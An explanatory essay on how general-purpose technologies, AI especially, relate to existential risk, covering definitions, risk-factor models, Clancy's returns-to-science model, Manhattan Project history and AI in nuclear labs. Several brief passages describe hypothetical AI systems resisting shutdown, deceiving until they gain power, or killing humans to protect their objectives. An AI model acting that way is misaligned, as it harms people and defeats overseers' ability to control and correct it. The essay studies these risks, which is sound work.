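# When a general-purpose technology counts as an existential risk

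## What general-purpose technology, dual use and existential risk mean

A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that leads to further inventions. Electricity and computing are the standard examples, and many economists now add artificial intelligence (AI). An existential risk is something that could directly cause human extinction or the permanent destruction of most of humanity's potential. The term can also mean the chance of such an outcome. Writers on the subject have mostly focused on particular dangers, such as nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a large asteroid. Many of them now include AI, partly because it can speed up science.

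AI and scientific research speed up almost all skilled work, so they can hasten both a new weapon and the vaccine that protects against it. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a RAND study for the US government, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) judged that AI amplifies existing risks from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The same study lists scientific discovery among the things that could make a pandemic less severe. A technology must do more than speed up dangerous work to count as an existential risk. Otherwise, electricity and universities would count too, and the label would not distinguish them from anything else.

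### General-purpose technologies and methods of inventing

Economists usually start from Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg's 1995 account of general-purpose technologies. As *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2018) restates it, a general-purpose technology has applications in many sectors, spawns further innovation in those sectors, and is improving rapidly. The electric motor, for example, changed manufacturing, farming, retail and house building. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists the factory system and the discipline of chemical engineering alongside steam engines and semiconductors, so the technology doesn't have to be a machine.

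Bresnahan and Trajtenberg studied a feedback loop in which a better motor makes it worthwhile to redesign a factory, redesigned factories raise the demand for motors, and that demand pays for the next improvement. They worried that firms would invest too little, because each firm captures only part of the gain it creates for the others. The loop also matters for risk, because a weapons programme that adopts a general-purpose technology gets improvements that hospitals, banks and advertisers have paid for.

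Generative AI fits the description of a general-purpose technology well. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence for each of the three traits. The first is wide adoption. About 17 percent of firms were using AI in March 2026, according to a representative US Census Bureau survey. A McKinsey survey weighted towards large corporations had found 88 percent a few months earlier, so big firms seem to have adopted AI much faster than small ones. The second is improvement, as the cost of training a model of a given size halved roughly every eight months through 2024. The third is that it leads to further inventions, which include AI agents that read and change software files by themselves. A review by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found the same three traits in the early evidence.

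Some inventions matter mainly because people can use them to make other inventions. The economist Zvi Griliches, writing about hybrid corn in 1957, called the technique behind it "the invention of a method of inventing". It let breeders develop new varieties suited to each locality, whereas a single better variety would have helped only some localities. Cockburn and colleagues give the optical lens as another example. People used it in spectacles and later in microscopes and telescopes, which opened new fields of research. A method of inventing can also be narrow, as with genetically engineered laboratory mice, which transformed biomedical research but not aerospace.

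Scientific research can be called a method of inventing methods, because it produced both hybridisation and the engineered mouse. On this view, the university was a new way to organise the search for such methods. Cockburn and colleagues thought deep learning, the technique behind current AI, looked like a rare case of a general-purpose technology that is also a method of inventing. Baily and colleagues reached the same view of generative AI eight years later. An ordinary invention makes some known activity cheaper, and its effect on growth fades once everyone has it. A general method of inventing can also speed up the arrival of new inventions, some of which will be dangerous.

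### Dual use

Knowledge or tools are dual use if they serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Uranium enrichment is dual use, since it supplies both power stations and bombs, but it is far from general-purpose. General-purpose technologies are practically always dual use, because they are used across most of the economy, including the arms industry. *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, reports dual-use capabilities in advanced AI models. Medicine draws on advances in the life sciences, but *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of extinction risks, reports that these advances also reduce the money, expertise and equipment needed to make a dangerous biological agent.

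So dual use cannot settle the puzzle, because it describes the purposes a technology can serve, not how much it helps either side. Even a technology that sped up attack and defence equally would not necessarily leave the world about as safe as before. A vaccine protects people only after they have received it, and halving the laboratory time on both sides would not shorten the time needed to manufacture and deliver it.

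### Existential and global catastrophe

In the most cited definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), a risk is existential if it could cause "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or drastically and permanently destroy that life's potential. Bostrom classifies risks by scope, from a single person to nearly all future generations, and by severity, from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. Existential risks are crushing in severity and affect nearly all future generations.

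Extinction is only one of Bostrom's four classes of existential risk. In the second, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which he defines as close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that is feasible. In the third, it reaches maturity in a form whose flaws can't be fixed. In the fourth, it reaches maturity in good shape but later ruins its prospects.

Toby Ord, another philosopher, defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*). *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) sorts such catastrophes by the outcome they lock in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world whose civilisation survives in a terrible form. Bostrom's wording covers any intelligent life that descends from Earth and Ord's refers to humanity,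 though Ord does not mean that only humans count. For weapons and AI, the two definitions are nearly equivalent, since under both an existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent destruction of most of humanity's potential.

Bostrom explains why permanence matters so much with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger step is from peace to the war that kills 99 percent. Parfit thought the step from 99 to 100 percent was much bigger, because it also removes all the history that would have followed. Bostrom roughly estimates that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, that history would contain 10<sup>18</sup> person-years, or about 10<sup>16</sup> lives of a century each, which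 is more than a million times the number of people alive today.

The argument needs the ethical premise that lives which would otherwise never begin have value. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that this premise is controversial. It follows easily if one judges outcomes by total welfare across all lives, but much less easily if one thinks an outcome can be bad only by being bad for particular people. Views that put reducing suffering far above increasing happiness may not support it at all. But she adds that people who reject the premise would probably still want a word for a permanent, worldwide tyranny, so the broader concept does not depend on Parfit's judgement.

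A global catastrophic risk is the chance of very great harm across the world from which humanity may still recover. It has no agreed threshold. One common proposal is 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish body that studies such risks, uses the deaths of a tenth of the world's population. The lower threshold includes the 1918 influenza pandemic. Taken literally, it also includes cancer, which kills about 10 million people a year, so Willis and colleagues infer that its users must mean new and sudden events. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) counts even a conventional world war or a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as "endurable", or recoverable, but adds that endurable does not mean acceptable.

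American law defines existential risk more narrowly. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, defines it as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction", which excludes even permanent collapse or tyranny. Global catastrophic risk covers events that would significantly harm or set back human civilisation at the global scale. A third term, "global catastrophic and existential threats", has a lower threshold than its name suggests, because the systemic failure of critical infrastructure is enough to qualify. The Act's examples of such threats include nuclear war, asteroids and threats from emerging technologies. An official can therefore put AI in this combined category without taking a view on whether it could cause human extinction.

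Even extinction can be defined in more than one way. Willis and colleagues note that some researchers count humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remain. Willis and colleagues read the statute broadly and assessed well-being and the stability of institutions as well as deaths.

### One war under two definitions

Nuclear war shows how much the choice of definition matters. The worst scenarios involve a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for years and harvests fail. One modelling team whose work ÓhÉigeartaigh reviews estimated that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between Russia and the United States, while another team expects less soot and a milder outcome. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

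If the grim estimate is right and, as in one of Greaves's examples, the survivors live at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns, the war is only a global catastrophe under the 2022 Act, because people are still alive. Under Bostrom's definition it is an existential catastrophe, of the type he calls unrecovered collapse, and Ord would agree. If the survivors' grandchildren rebuild civilisation instead, the death toll and the classification under the Act stay the same, but the war is no longer existential under Bostrom's or Ord's definition.

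Under the Act's definition, a technology whose worst effect was to bring about such a war could never be an existential risk, even if humanity lost nearly as much as it would through extinction. That definition seems too narrow for deciding which technologies deserve the most caution. The broader definition, however, depends on a forecast. Survivors could not be sure whether civilization would recover in a thousand years, and Bostrom concedes that anyone who predicts permanent collapse needs to explain why people would not rebuild. Much of the disagreement over whether a given danger is existential is about that explanation rather than the number of deaths.

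### The four criteria

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes four uses of the word "risk": an unwanted event, the cause of that event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its severity. "AI increases existential risk" is a claim about probability, while "AI is an existential risk" is usually a claim about causes. The first can be true while the second is false if AI only raises the probability of a catastrophe that something else would cause. A technology that does this is a risk factor.

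The routes from AI to catastrophe that ÓhÉigeartaigh describes differ in whether AI is the direct cause. People might use AI to fight more destructive wars, or AI might speed up other sciences beyond society's ability to understand and govern them. In both cases, the direct cause of death would be a weapon or a pathogen. People might also lose control of a highly capable AI system whose goals differ from theirs, in which case the system itself would be the cause.

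Four criteria help tell these cases apart. Uplift is how much more an actor can achieve with the technology than with the other means available. Scale is whether the resulting harm could end humanity or permanently cripple it. Irreversibility means there is no realistic way to undo the harm, or to take back the capability once it has spread. Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out long sequences of actions without human direction.

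Uplift enables people to do something they could not do before, whereas acceleration helps them finish work they could already do sooner or more cheaply. A state laboratory that finishes in three years instead of five has gained acceleration, while a small group that succeeds at something previously beyond its ability has gained uplift. Whether help counts as uplift depends on the baseline used for comparison. Help that looks impressive compared with what a novice could do unaided may add little for someone with internet search and a good library.

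People who apply these criteria to AI also use the terms "capability threshold" and "open-weight model." A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarized by the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, treats such "if-then" commitments as one of several layers of protection. An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone can run or alter it. Its safeguards are easier to remove, and IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a digest of the same report, adds that its misuse is harder to prevent and trace. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a model it runs as a service can restrict the service the same day, but it can't restrict copies that people have already downloaded.

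## Direct cause, risk factor or faster timetable

A general-purpose technology can contribute to a catastrophe in three ways. It can be the direct cause, as an AI system would be if it escaped human control and killed people. It can be a risk factor, which makes a catastrophe from another source more likely, for example by enabling more groups to obtain a weapon. Or it can bring the catastrophe forward, so that people build a weapon in 2050 that they would otherwise have built in 2060.

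The benefit of giving up a technology depends on its role in a catastrophe. If the technology would cause the catastrophe directly, giving it up would prevent that catastrophe. If the technology is only a risk factor, the catastrophe would become less likely but could still happen. If the technology only makes the catastrophe happen sooner, giving it up would delay the catastrophe, and the value of the delay would depend on what people did with the extra time.

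One technology can play all three roles, as AI might. Any harm AI caused directly could be sudden, or it could be a gradual loss of human influence.

### Origin, scaling and endgame

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020), three Oxford researchers divide an extinction event into stages. At its origin, something starts to cause serious damage. During scaling, the damage becomes global. In the endgame, it reaches the last survivors or leaves them unable to keep the species going. Prevention, response and resilience are the matching defences. The probability that a given danger causes extinction within some period is the product of three factors:

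P(extinction) = P(origin) × P(scaling | origin) × P(endgame | scaling)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a kind of attack has a 20 percent chance of happening this century, a 10 percent chance of becoming global if it happens, and a 1 percent chance of killing everyone if it becomes global. The chance of extinction is then 0.02 percent. Halving any of the three factors halves the result, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise people to look for the factor they can halve the most times. A large asteroid is almost certain to do global damage if it hits, so they would spend money on deflecting it and on securing food, and little on keeping the damage from becoming global.

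An engineered pandemic started by terrorists has a malicious origin, scales by spreading from person to person, and reaches survivors because people carry it with them. To kill everyone directly, it would have to reach submarine crews and isolated peoples. A nuclear war that begins with a false alarm has an accidental origin, scales because a few people command enormous force, and threatens survivors by ruining harvests.

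Only one of the paper's five worked examples has a general-purpose technology as the direct cause. In that example, unforeseen rapid learning produces an AI agent that kills humans to stop them interfering with its objectives. Unlike a virus or a cold summer, the agent could look for survivors and anticipate their plans.

The four criteria bear on different factors:

- **Uplift** mainly raises P(origin), because more people who can build a weapon means more chances that someone will use one. It can also raise the later factors if it leads to a worse weapon.
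- **Scale** concerns P(scaling | origin) and P(endgame | scaling).
- **Irreversibility** of the harm bears on the endgame, since survivors who can recover have not suffered an existential catastrophe. Irreversible spread of a capability instead keeps P(origin) high year after year.
- **Autonomy** can raise all three factors. An autonomous system needs no human attacker, might act faster than people can respond, and could pursue survivors.

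The formula covers only extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues include a collapse of civilisation if it later leads to extinction, even if that takes hundreds or thousands of years. To cover existential catastrophe in the broader sense, the last factor would also have to include a collapse that people survive but never recover from. A permanent worldwide tyranny fits the formula less well, because it could arise without an earlier global disaster.

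### Risk factors

Toby Ord defines a risk factor as any event or state of affairs that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or weakens people's ability to respond to one (as summarised in Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*). The usual example is a war between great powers. Such a war need not threaten humanity's survival by itself, but it could push governments to use nuclear or biological weapons, or to fund the development of worse ones.

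A risk factor can be far removed from the disaster it contributes to. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of aviation's deadliest accident, a collision between two planes on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic to the one where they collided, and the congestion stopped controllers from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off. The attack contributed to the collision indirectly, by removing the measure that would have prevented it.

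A risk factor can matter more than a direct cause because it can affect many dangers at once. If a great-power war raised each of six separate dangers from 1 percent to 1.5 percent, it would add about 3 percentage points of risk, as much as three new 1 percent dangers.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen apply the idea to AI that existed or was close to deployment in 2022. They focus on how it affects power relations and information security. Governments that believe they are in an AI race may cooperate less, skimp on safety and invest in autonomous weapons. Large technology companies can resist regulation, as Facebook did in 2021 when it restricted Australian news outlets during a dispute over a proposed law. AI surveillance gives states more power over their citizens. None of these effects requires AI with human-level general intelligence.

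These routes are plausible, but the paper doesn't estimate how much risk they add, and by design it mostly leaves out AI's benefits. It therefore gives more support to the claim that AI can be a risk factor than to the claim that AI raises existential risk on balance. Much of the argument about rivalry between states would also apply to earlier technologies that great powers competed over.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

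Some discoveries might be ruinous because of how the world is governed. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black one by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Once drawn, a ball cannot be put back. Bostrom thinks humanity has so far avoided a black ball through luck rather than care.

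Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Only nine states have real nuclear bombs, which need fissile material that is very hard to produce. In the imagined history, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers the easy method in 1933. If he doesn't explain the danger, his colleagues will keep publishing, but explaining it spreads the secret. If the government banned nuclear physics, people would wonder what it was hiding, and scientists abroad would find the method anyway. Even in the version he calls optimistic, many cities are destroyed and the authorities impose strict surveillance.

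Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, and countries cannot reliably solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

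Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilisation is not necessarily doomed, because better policing or global governance might stabilise the world, though the changes might have to be drastic. He thinks protection against some black balls would require real-time surveillance of the whole world, which would bring serious dangers of its own.

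He defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He sets the threshold well below existential catastrophe because he wants to know what would justify such drastic measures. He also defines a stronger version about existential catastrophe, which needs a separate argument because a weapon that let small groups destroy cities could devastate civilisation without threatening humanity's survival.

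AI might itself be a black ball, or it might help people invent one. *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools*, a 2024 page by the research group AI Impacts, includes both possibilities. AI could also just speed up the drawing. If the urn contains a black ball, people who draw twice as fast will reach it in half the time, but they will also reach protective inventions sooner. The total risk depends on how long the vulnerability stays open. In Bostrom's terms, it opens when someone makes the dangerous discovery and closes when affordable protection arrives or people lose the ability to use the discovery.

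### When a danger comes sooner

Let *h* be the chance of catastrophe in each year that a danger exists without a defence, and let *T* be the number of such years. The chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − *h*, and the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − *h*)<sup>*T*</sup>. The total chance of catastrophe is therefore:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*T*</sup>

This assumes that the yearly chance stays constant and that the defence, once it arrives, works completely. The numbers below are only for illustration.

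| What changes | Yearly chance | Years without a defence | Total chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% | 50 | 4.9% |
| The danger comes 10 years sooner | 0.1% | 60 | 5.8% |
| The danger and the defence both come 10 years sooner | 0.1% | 50 | 4.9% |
| The yearly chance doubles | 0.2% | 50 | 9.5% |

In the second case, the technology doesn't make anyone more able to attack in a given year, but it still raises the total risk by almost a percentage point, so it is a risk factor as well as an accelerant. If both dates move by ten years, the total risk is unchanged. Doubling the yearly chance, as uplift might do by adding potential attackers, raises the total risk much more than ten extra years of exposure.

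If no defence ever arrives, the total chance of catastrophe approaches 100 percent over time, no matter when the danger begins. At a risk of 0.1 percent a year, it reaches 63 percent after a thousand years. Bringing the danger forward then leaves people with fewer safe years but doesn't change the eventual odds.

Faster research differs from moving both dates by ten years because it saves more time on long projects than on short ones. Suppose the danger is 20 years away and the defence 70. If all research runs 25 percent faster, the danger arrives in 16 years and the defence in 56. The period without a defence shrinks from 50 years to 40, and the total chance falls from 4.9 to 3.9 percent. But if the defence depends on building factories or negotiating treaties, and still takes 70 years, the period grows to 54 years and the chance rises to 5.3 percent. So whether general acceleration is dangerous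 depends heavily on what is delaying the defence.

### Clancy's model of faster science

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023), Matt Clancy, then a research fellow at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, applies similar reasoning to science as a whole. He compares a world in which science continues as usual with one in which it stops for a year. The pause leaves later generations somewhat poorer and less healthy, but it also delays what he calls the "time of perils", when advances in biology allow small groups to cause engineered pandemics. He does not model dangers from AI itself.

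He introduces the trade-off with a parent who wants a child and a future grandchild to do well. The child will be born just as the time of perils begins, and the parent can delay that time by a year by pausing science. Let *d* be the extra yearly chance of death and *U* the value of one lifetime. An extra year of peril reduces expected value by 2*dU*, because if the child dies, the grandchild is never born. A year of science raises the value of the grandchild's life by about 0.125 percent through income and 0.261 percent through health. The loss and gain are equal when 2*d* is 0.386 percent, so *d* is about 0.2 percent. If *d* is smaller than that, science should continue.

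The full model covers everyone alive now and in the future. Clancy assumes that scientific discoveries take 20 years to become technology and another 54 to spread around the world, so they benefit the average person after 74 years. He also assumes that the time of perils begins in 15 years, and that each year there is a 2 percent chance that past trends stop being a useful guide, for instance because AI transforms the economy. In the baseline version, the break-even value of *d* is 0.1545 percent a year. It falls to about 0.12 percent in his preferred version, which treats health more realistically.

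Clancy estimates the actual danger from a forecasting tournament with 170 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with strong records on short-term questions, and the rest were subject experts. He infers an extra yearly death rate of 0.0021 percent from the superforecasters and 0.0385 percent from the experts. Both are well below the break-even rate. In the baseline model, a dollar spent on science does 326 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year if the superforecasters are right, and 239 times as much if the experts are.

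The answer is much less clear when extinction is included. Clancy infers a yearly extinction risk during the time of perils of 1 in 625,000 from the superforecasters and 1 in 4,375 from the experts. With the more realistic treatment of health, he calculates that a pause would be worthwhile if humanity's long-term future were worth more than about 19,000 years of the world's present welfare on the superforecasters' figure, or 95 years on the experts'. Many people who expect civilisation to last for centuries would therefore want to slow science if they trusted the experts.

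Clancy trusts the superforecasters more than the experts. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. Those most worried about AI also gave higher odds of disasters such as asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes, which suggests they were pessimistic in general. This evidence is indirect, because someone can predict other forecasters' answers well and still be wrong about extinction. Also, only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity. Clancy estimates about a 6 percent chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk, but accepts that the losses in that case could outweigh the gains in all the others.

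The baseline model assumes that faster science makes the dangerous period start sooner but not end sooner, which is the least favorable assumption for acceleration. Clancy also considers whether science could shorten this "time of perils". Researchers can change direction quickly in a crisis. About 5 percent of new papers published after May 2020 concerned COVID-19. The experts' forecasts also imply that the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic killing more than 1 percent of people will fall from 0.41 percent in 2030–2050 to 0.13 percent later in the century. If better science is the reason, speeding it up could reduce the total risk. The forecasts don't show how much of the fall the experts attribute to science.

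It may also be too late for a pause in basic science to help. The necessary discoveries might already be published, and AI progress might determine when attackers can use them. In that case, a pause would sacrifice the benefits of the research without delaying the danger, and only slowing AI could delay it.

### Differential technology development

People can try to shorten the gap between a danger and its defence by changing the order in which technologies arrive. Differential technology development, which Bostrom recommended in *Existential Risks*, means delaying dangerous technologies and hastening protective ones. It does not require slower progress overall, and a government could pursue it just by spending more on detecting outbreaks.

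The mathematician John von Neumann doubted in 1955 that such a separation could last. Clancy quotes his view that helpful and dangerous methods are so entangled in every field that nobody can ever "separate the lions from the lambs". Von Neumann thought even military secrecy kept a field of science apart for perhaps five years. Clancy replies that several years could be quite valuable if AI is about to transform society. In the example above, delaying the danger by five years would cut the total chance from 4.9 to 4.4 percent if the defence still came on time.

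Von Neumann's objection is especially strong for general-purpose technologies, since practically all of them are dual use. People have more control over how a technology is applied. For example, they can use AI to screen orders for synthetic DNA, or give those who maintain important software early access to a new model. But someone has to pay for those uses, and an attacker may need to succeed only once, while defenders have to protect people nearly everywhere.

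### Would electricity count too?

AI Impacts sets out a simple argument that AI is an existential risk because it will speed up the development of technologies that would endanger humanity, and will give more people access to them. One counterargument on the same page is that many technologies speed up progress, and it isn't clear that AI is worse than the others. Electricity is an example, since no modern weapons laboratory could operate without it.

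Electricity probably raised existential risk. People could not have built today's nuclear arsenals or laboratories without it, so it was arguably a risk factor for the dangers that came with them. But a decision about a technology today concerns the effect of adding more of it. Practically everyone capable of building a dangerous weapon already has electricity, so another power station hardly affects the yearly chance of catastrophe. AI, by contrast, is still improving and spreading, and it may still change what people can do and which people can do it.

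AI may also reduce the need for willing helpers. AI Impacts points out that large projects have so far required many people's labour, which has made it difficult to carry out projects that most people would refuse to join and some would try to stop. Electric motors replaced muscle power, but a weapons programme still needed scientists and engineers who would cooperate. AI that could do most of their work would let a few people attempt what once took a large organisation. AI Impacts concedes that this argument shows only the direction of the effect, not its strength, which is why measurements of uplift matter.

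AI could also be a direct cause of an existential catastrophe because, unlike a power grid, it could choose a course of action and try to prevent people from shutting it down. This possibility doesn't prove that any existing AI system is an existential risk. The comparison with electricity still defeats an argument based on acceleration alone.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and think people should treat it much as they treated electricity. They also call electricity and the internet "normal", so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI's main economic effects to take decades, because firms have to build products, change how they work and satisfy regulators. Electric power did little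 for measured productivity until factory owners had redesigned their buildings around it, nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect bioterrorists to find some use for language models, as people in most fields do. They argue that bioterrorism is still no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about bioweapons is already widely available online. Restricting access to dangerous materials and equipment would work against attackers whether or not they use AI. They prefer this kind of resilience to limiting who can have powerful models, partly because defenders need those models too.

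Catastrophic misalignment occurs when an AI system causes disaster by acting against the intentions of its developer or user. In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call this a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that research might settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid that was estimated to have about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They also expect organisations to test systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones. A system might behave well only until it had gained power, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on.

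Their critics dispute both the forecast and the conclusions drawn from it. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, argues against six of their theses, including slow diffusion and the low priority they give to speculative risks. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a separate reply, argues that gradual effects would not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. It accepts that their policy conclusions may be right, but argues that defence matters more because AI is abnormal.

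AI's slow spread through the economy offers little reassurance about misuse, because an attacker does not have to reorganize a company to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson agrees with them about the economy but thinks AI is abnormal because it can gain dangerous abilities that its developers did not foresee. They answer that misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. A biological attack still requires materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can intervene at those points.

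Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restrictions on AI would gain little time, since open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. By the arithmetic above, a delay of a few months has little value unless governments use it to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have a poor record of investing in resilience. This weakens their case considerably, because defences that governments don't build can't shorten the period of danger.

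Their comparison with the internet also depends on what AI adds. If a model only repeats information people can already find, it is hard to see why bioterrorism should count as an AI risk. If it supplies some of the practical skill that attackers have lacked, the comparison fails, although controls on materials would still help. Those controls would do much less against an AI system that was itself the direct cause of a catastrophe. Their original essay leaves out military AI, which they call a concern that needs separate analysis, so it offers little reassurance about AI's effect on nuclear war.

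## How general technologies contribute to nuclear danger

A general-purpose technology can add to nuclear danger by helping someone obtain a nuclear weapon, or by making a government more likely to use the weapons it already has. Building a first bomb requires material and factories that very few people can get. Nine states already have nuclear weapons, and one mistaken decision in any of them could start a nuclear war.

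### The secrecy debate of 1939 and 1940

Nuclear weapons grew out of basic research. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, who were working in Berlin and not looking for a weapon, found evidence that uranium atoms could split. Leo Szilard, who by then lived in New York, quickly saw the danger because he had thought of a nuclear chain reaction five years earlier. In February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was studying the same question, to suggest keeping such results out of the journals.

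Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University, disliked the idea of withholding results but agreed to delay publication. Joliot-Curie refused because he doubted that every laboratory would keep quiet, and some American results were already public. His team published in March and April 1939, and the Columbia physicists then published too. Within days of the April paper, scientists in Germany wrote to their government about nuclear explosives.

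A second attempt to control the publication of fission research was more successful. In 1940, with Europe at war, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded the editors of American journals to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. The journals could record when each paper arrived, so physicists did not lose credit by waiting.

Keeping fission research secret probably slowed Germany a little. Fermi's group withheld one measurement that German physicists later got wrong, and the error led them away from an approach that would have worked. Historians disagree about how much the error mattered, since Germany also put far less money and labour into its project. But secrecy drew Soviet attention to the research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American researchers had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.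 With help from spies, the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the United States.

One refusal was enough to end Szilard's plan, while Breit needed only a few editors to cooperate. Holding back a general-purpose technology would be harder than what either of them attempted, because firms across the economy want each improvement in AI, whereas fission had no commercial users in 1940.

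### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, a group of physicists met at Berkeley under Robert Oppenheimer to discuss bomb design. Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough to start a fusion reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to cross the country and tell Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, in person.

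Hans Bethe calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, because the hot air would lose energy by radiation faster than the reaction could supply it. Edward Teller and two colleagues set out the argument in a report dated 1946, a year after the first nuclear test. They reached the same conclusion but still recommended more work, because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

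Compton later recalled that he would have stopped the project if the chance of an atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere had exceeded about three in a million. Bethe rejected that account and said such ignition was impossible. If Compton's limit had been real, it would have allowed an expected loss of about 7,000 lives among the 2.3 billion people then alive, and far more counting the generations that would never have existed.

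Before the first nuclear test in 1945, Manhattan Project physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. This was an early case of scientists checking their own research for an existential outcome, one the bomb could have caused directly, without a war. Only a small circle of insiders reviewed the calculation, and the public had no say. The check worked because the question came down to well-understood physics, but the same kind of calculation could go wrong. In 1954 the American Castle Bravo test released about two and a half times the expected energy because its designers had overlooked a reaction. Nobody can calculate the chance that a government will start a nuclear war as firmly, because it depends on what people decide.

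### Why knowledge alone does not make a bomb

The basic physics of nuclear weapons has been public for decades, but a weapons programme also needs many engineers, years of funding, and nuclear material that only large, specialised plants can produce. Governments guard this material and restrict exports of the equipment used to make it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that civilian plants do not divert material to weapons. Libya bought weapon plans from a smuggling network but still had no bomb when it gave up its programme in 2003.

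Detection is less reliable than physical control. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors missed much of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. Still, a project that needs large plants and thousands of workers gives other governments many chances to notice it and time to respond.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), a paper on the Apertus family of open-weight models, leaves nuclear weapons out of its tests. It considers an attacker trying to make an indiscriminate weapon at home, who would struggle to obtain nuclear components, assemble them correctly and prepare them for delivery. It adds that such tests do matter for frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. This reasoning applies to individuals and small groups, but not to a government that already has reactors, factories and physicists.

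A model that explains nuclear physics well gives a small group little help with the hardest part of building a nuclear weapon, which is developing the necessary industry. A general technology would change this if it made that industry much cheaper or easier to hide. AI could save time for a state that already has an industrial base, even if the state would have succeeded without it.

### AI in the weapons laboratories

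The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. In June 2026 it announced Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that its engineers developed with AI, high-performance computing and 3D printing (NNSA, 2026). They went from design to flight test on a "sharply compressed timeline" and at lower cost. The vehicle is a proof of concept under the Genesis Mission, a government programme for using AI in research. Anthropic has suggested that its Claude models could draw on fifty years of the department's research under the same programme.

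On this evidence, AI has sped up work on such vehicles, which the United States could already design and test. Work on warheads is mostly secret, so the public record is too limited to show whether AI has changed what the laboratories can do.

NNSA also works with Anthropic to detect misuse. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (August 2025) reported that the two had worked together for over a year and had built a classifier, a program that sorts nuclear conversations into harmless and concerning ones. NNSA supplied a list of risk indicators. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*, the developers then tested the classifier on more than 300 artificial prompts, and NNSA checked its answers. The classifier was 96 percent accurate. Anthropic already uses it on real Claude conversations and planned to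 share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

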